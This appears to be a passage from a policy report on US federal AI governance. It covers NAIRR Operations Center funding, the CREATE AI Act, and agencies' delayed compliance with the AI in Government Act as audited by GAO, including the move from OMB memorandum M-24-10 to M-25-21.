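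The Operations Center will build a single NAIRR website, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot. NSF is giving it $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force's full estimate averaged about $442 million a year, roughly 63 times as much.

That ratio is misleading because the two sums pay for different things. About 85 percent of the task force's budget was for computers, data and other resources. NSF's call does not allow the award to be used to buy or run the computers researchers use for their projects. Those computers come from other federal programmes and the private partners, and NSF's announcement does not give their total value.

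A fairer comparison is with the task force's budget for the operator alone, which was about $60 million a year after a more expensive first year. The Operations Center gets about 12 percent of that, though the two jobs differ. The task force's operator would have spent $15 million a year on technical development and helped to run the competitions for suppliers, which the Operations Center will not do. Separately funded teams also still handle some of the pilot's work.

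The task force budgeted $10 million a year for the website and for linking resources together, and $15 million a year for training and user support. Both are core jobs of the Operations Center, which gets $7 million a year for everything it does, less than a third of the combined $25 million. The Operations Center is therefore much smaller than the task force planned, though nowhere near 63 times smaller.

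### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) would put the NAIRR into law. It had not passed either chamber by early September 2026.

The House version, H.R. 2385, has got further. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) records that the bill was introduced on 26 March 2025 and that the committee approved an amended text 29–0 on 25 June 2026. It shows no later step by early September. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, among the bill's supporters.

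Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker introduced their version in the Senate on 29 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee that day. The sponsors also want the NAIRR to make AI safer and more reliable, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026).

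NSF will review the NAIRR Operations Center after two years, and continued funding depends on the center's performance, NSF's priorities and available funds, although Government Executive describes the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. A statute establishing the NAIRR would make it harder for a future administration to drop, but Congress would still have to appropriate money to run it.

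## What did the AI in Government Act require, and did agencies do it?

The AI in Government Act assigned tasks to GSA, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). GSA already had its AI Center of Excellence when the Act passed. In March 2024, about two and a half years late, OMB issued its memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI. By July 2025, OPM had still not created or updated a job category for AI.

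### The three orders and their deadlines

Section 103 gives the AI Center of Excellence seven duties, mostly informational and advisory. The center must bring together AI specialists from agencies, companies and universities, publish information about agencies' AI projects, and advise agencies on buying and using AI. It also advises OMB and OSTP on policy. It has no power over other agencies. Section 103 expires after five years.

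Section 104 matters most. According to the Act's text, OMB's memorandum to agencies must cover four subjects:

- policies for buying and using AI, including which officials are responsible for it;
- ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil rights, civil liberties and security;
- best practices for finding and reducing unintended consequences and discriminatory effects on groups protected by federal law;
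- a template for the agencies' own plans.

Within 180 days of the memorandum, every agency must publish either a plan for following it or a statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB must update the memorandum at least every two years, and agencies must publish new plans after each update.

Section 105 required OPM to identify the skills needed for AI work and to create a job category for it or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate how many AI staff each agency had and forecast how many it would need in two and five years. The Act sets no penalty for missing its deadlines.

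| Duty | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| OPM's work plan for Congress | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| OMB's draft memorandum | 25 June 2021 | 1 November 2023 |
| OMB's final memorandum | 23 September 2021 | March 2024 |
| OPM's list of AI skills | June 2022 | July 2023 |
| OPM's staff estimate and forecast | June 2022 | By May 2024 |
| OPM's job category | June 2022 | Not done by July 2025 |

### The missing memorandum

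OMB told GAO in 2023 that it was working on the Act's requirements, but did not say when it would finish. GAO's report gives no reason for the delay.

OMB had issued a different AI memorandum, M-21-06, in November 2020, as Order 13859 had called for. It advises agencies on regulating AI in the private sector and does not cover the AI that agencies use themselves. The two memoranda are easy to confuse, partly because agencies with regulatory powers also had to send OMB plans under M-21-06. Even GAO's 2023 report at one point describes the Act's plans as following "the memorandum on regulation", although its findings treat the two separately.

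The delay pushed back every agency's plan, because the 180 days for writing one start only when OMB issues its memorandum. The plans would have been due in March 2022 if OMB had met its deadline, but they were instead due in September 2024. Some agencies went ahead without guidance. NASA, for example, published a framework for the ethical use of AI in April 2021. GSA told GAO that it would wait for an expected executive order and OMB memorandum before writing a plan required by order 13960.

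Meanwhile, the number of federal AI contracts rose from 472 in 2022 to 961 in 2024, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

Biden's Executive Order 14110 finally prompted the memorandum. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and told GAO that the final version would also satisfy the Act. OMB issued it as memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024.

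Agencies carried out Biden's order much faster than they did the Act. GAO reported in September 2024 that, within about eight months of the signing, agencies had fully met all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that it checked. The comparison is rough, since GAO chose which requirements to check and interest in AI had grown greatly since 2021. Still, it suggests that White House pressure moved agencies more than a statutory deadline did.

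### A second law that relied on the first

Congress passed another law on agencies' use of AI, the Advancing American AI Act, while OMB still had not issued its memorandum. The act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. It is closely connected to the AI in Government Act, and Title 40 of the U.S. Code prints it just before that act.

The newer law required OMB to consider, among other things, the principles in order 13960 and advice from civil rights experts, universities and industry when writing the section 104 memorandum. It did not set a new deadline for the memorandum, but it gave OMB until December 2023 to find a way to ensure that AI contracts followed the section 104 guidance. The guidance was meant to come first, but OMB did not finalize it until three months after that date.

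The Advancing American AI Act also wrote order 13960's inventories into law. For five years, OMB must require agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI and publish the lists where the law allows. The act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely, and its inventory rule does not apply to the Defense Department. Its definition of an AI system also leaves out common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

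OMB also had to choose four new uses of AI that would link separate sets of government data. It had to start pilots within a year and have working systems by December 2025. The pilot and contract provisions expire in December 2027, and the five-year inventory requirement ends about two months later. The duty to update the section 104 memorandum lasts well into the 2030s.

### What the audits found

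Stanford University researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho made an early attempt to check compliance in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). They looked for public evidence that the government had carried out the AI in Government Act and Trump's two AI orders, and found it for fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. The share actually carried out may have been higher, since an agency could have done the work without publishing it.

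GAO could ask for unpublished documents. Between April 2022 and December 2023, it examined whether OMB, OSTP and 23 large civilian agencies had met 18 requirements from the Act, the two Trump orders and M-21-06. It compared each agency's documents with the legal text and rated each requirement as fully, partly or not implemented.

Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, twelve had met some, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt from Executive Order 13960. The ten did not need a section 104 plan to be counted as meeting all their requirements, because GAO marked those plans "pending" until OMB produced its guidance.

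Twenty agencies had submitted inventories, which together listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only about 200 of those were in operation. Fifteen of the inventories had missing or inaccurate information. The State Department, for instance, later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, according to GAO's later report, three agencies had carried out four of them. Only two of the 35 concerned the AI in Government Act, and the rest came from the executive orders and M-21-06, so this poor result is little evidence of how well agencies followed the Act.

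Those two recommendations were for OMB to issue complete guidance and for OPM to finish its work on AI jobs. Neither was among the four completed by July 2025. In May 2024, GAO found that OMB's guidance met most of the Act's requirements but lacked the template for agencies' plans.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

After revoking order 14110, Trump ordered a revision of M-24-10. OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, replaced one from September 2024. The Act would have required an update to M-24-10 by March 2026 anyway. GAO counts the next two years from M-25-21, so the next update is due by 3 April 2027.

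Much of Biden's system for managing AI survived. Each agency still needs a chief AI officer, and the largest ones need a board of senior officials to oversee their use of AI. Agencies must still publish yearly inventories, and a council of chief AI officers continues to coordinate their work. M-25-21 also required the largest agencies to publish AI strategies by 30 September 2025, and all agencies to write policies on generative AI by the end of that year.

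Denford and colleagues describe Biden's approach as "governance-led adoption" and Trump's as "adoption-led governance". They argue that under Trump, managing risk supports the wider use of AI but no longer sets the conditions for it. The titles and aims of the memoranda fit that description.

Their evidence from the council's membership is weaker. They report that 89 percent of the Trump-era members came from government jobs, compared with 19 percent under Biden. But they classified Biden's members by their job before joining the council and Trump's by their current job. Members of a council of agency officials have government jobs, so the method could account for much of the difference.

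The public also can't easily tell who holds some of the posts. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, lists the chief AI officer as unknown at the Energy, Justice, Homeland Security and Housing departments, among others, though those posts are not necessarily vacant. Several other agencies have only an acting officer.

M-24-10 divided risky uses of AI into two categories, those that affect people's safety and those that affect their rights. M-25-21 combines them into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep humans in charge of it. People harmed by decisions made with the system should be able to get a human review and,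 where appropriate, appeal.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of the reasons.

### Does the new memorandum still cover discrimination?

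M-24-10 required agencies to assess the impact on equity and fairness of AI that affected people's rights, and to reduce any "algorithmic discrimination" they found. GAO's summary of M-25-21 lists no equivalent requirement. The closest is the duty to monitor high-impact systems for harmful effects, including those that may break civil rights laws.

This is arguably enough, because testing, monitoring and human review can all reveal discrimination, and the Act lets OMB decide which practices are best. GAO's 2025 report also treats M-25-21 as the memorandum that section 104 requires.

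But beyond general safeguards, the Act calls for best practices for "identifying, assessing, and mitigating any discriminatory impact or bias" against protected groups, and for policies on identifying the data used to train AI systems. An agency could monitor a system for legal violations without learning how to measure whether it treats one group worse than another. GAO checked the earlier guidance against the Act clause by clause but did not do the same for M-25-21, so its listing does not settle whether M-25-21 satisfies the Act. Judging by its wording, M-25-21 appears to satisfy the bias clause only weakly.

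Trump's executive order 14319 of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to follow "unbiased AI principles". These principles cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality rather than discrimination against people protected by law, which is the Act's concern, so the order does not fill the gap.

### The agencies' plans

In M-25-21, OMB said it would supply the template that agencies had lacked in 2024, and required them to publish their plans by 30 September 2025. GSA's plan, in *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), is dated the same day. GovCIO Media also cites plans from OPM, the Interior Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

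GSA's strategy starts with low-risk tools for general office use, then adds AI to particular programmes, and finally builds it into the agency's main systems. Congress wanted every agency to publish this kind of plan, though agencies without AI could publish a short declaration instead. A published plan shows what an agency intends to do, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

### AI jobs

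OPM officials objected to part of the agency's task, telling GAO that a single job category for AI would not suit agencies because people in many occupations do AI work. They also blamed delays on competing demands from Congress, and expected to decide on a category by September 2023.

This is a reasonable objection to creating a new category, because a statistician, a lawyer and a software engineer may all work on AI without having the same job. But Congress had let OPM update an existing category instead, and OPM had not done that either.

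OPM did make progress on its other tasks. By May 2024 GAO accepted that OPM had estimated the number of AI positions and forecast future needs. The year before, GAO had found no documents to support the same claim. GAO's audit also counted OPM's inventory of programmes that lend staff between agencies as a success, but that task came from Executive Order 13960, not the Act.

### What happened to the AI Center of Excellence?

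GSA was the only one of the three agencies to meet its main duty on time. By 2023 the center had held government-wide events, run working groups and published a guide to AI for agencies. GSA had also set up a related AI Community of Practice, a network for federal staff to share advice, with about 1,200 members from 60 agencies.

Section 103 was due to expire on 27 December 2025 and probably did, since no extension is known. The official compilation of the spending law, the U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021*, includes amendments up to 3 February 2026 and still lists the AI in Government Act by name. That listing doesn't show that section 103 was extended, because the rest of the AI in Government Act would remain in force without it.

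GSA's AI work continued. Four days after the expiry date, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) said it was "full speed ahead" for the government's AI plans. In August 2026, a GSA official said some technology companies had agreed to extend temporary AI offers to agencies (FedScoop, 2026).

The center itself is harder to find. GSA's *SI governance*, a page updated in October 2026, links to the Community of Practice and to GSA's general "Centers of Excellence", but does not name the AI center. In September 2026, Trump told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". GSA may have kept the center under another name or moved its work elsewhere.

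GSA does not need section 103 to help other agencies with AI. It started the center before Congress required one. But if the section has lapsed, it no longer requires GSA to bring specialists together, publish information about other agencies' projects or advise the White House on AI policy.
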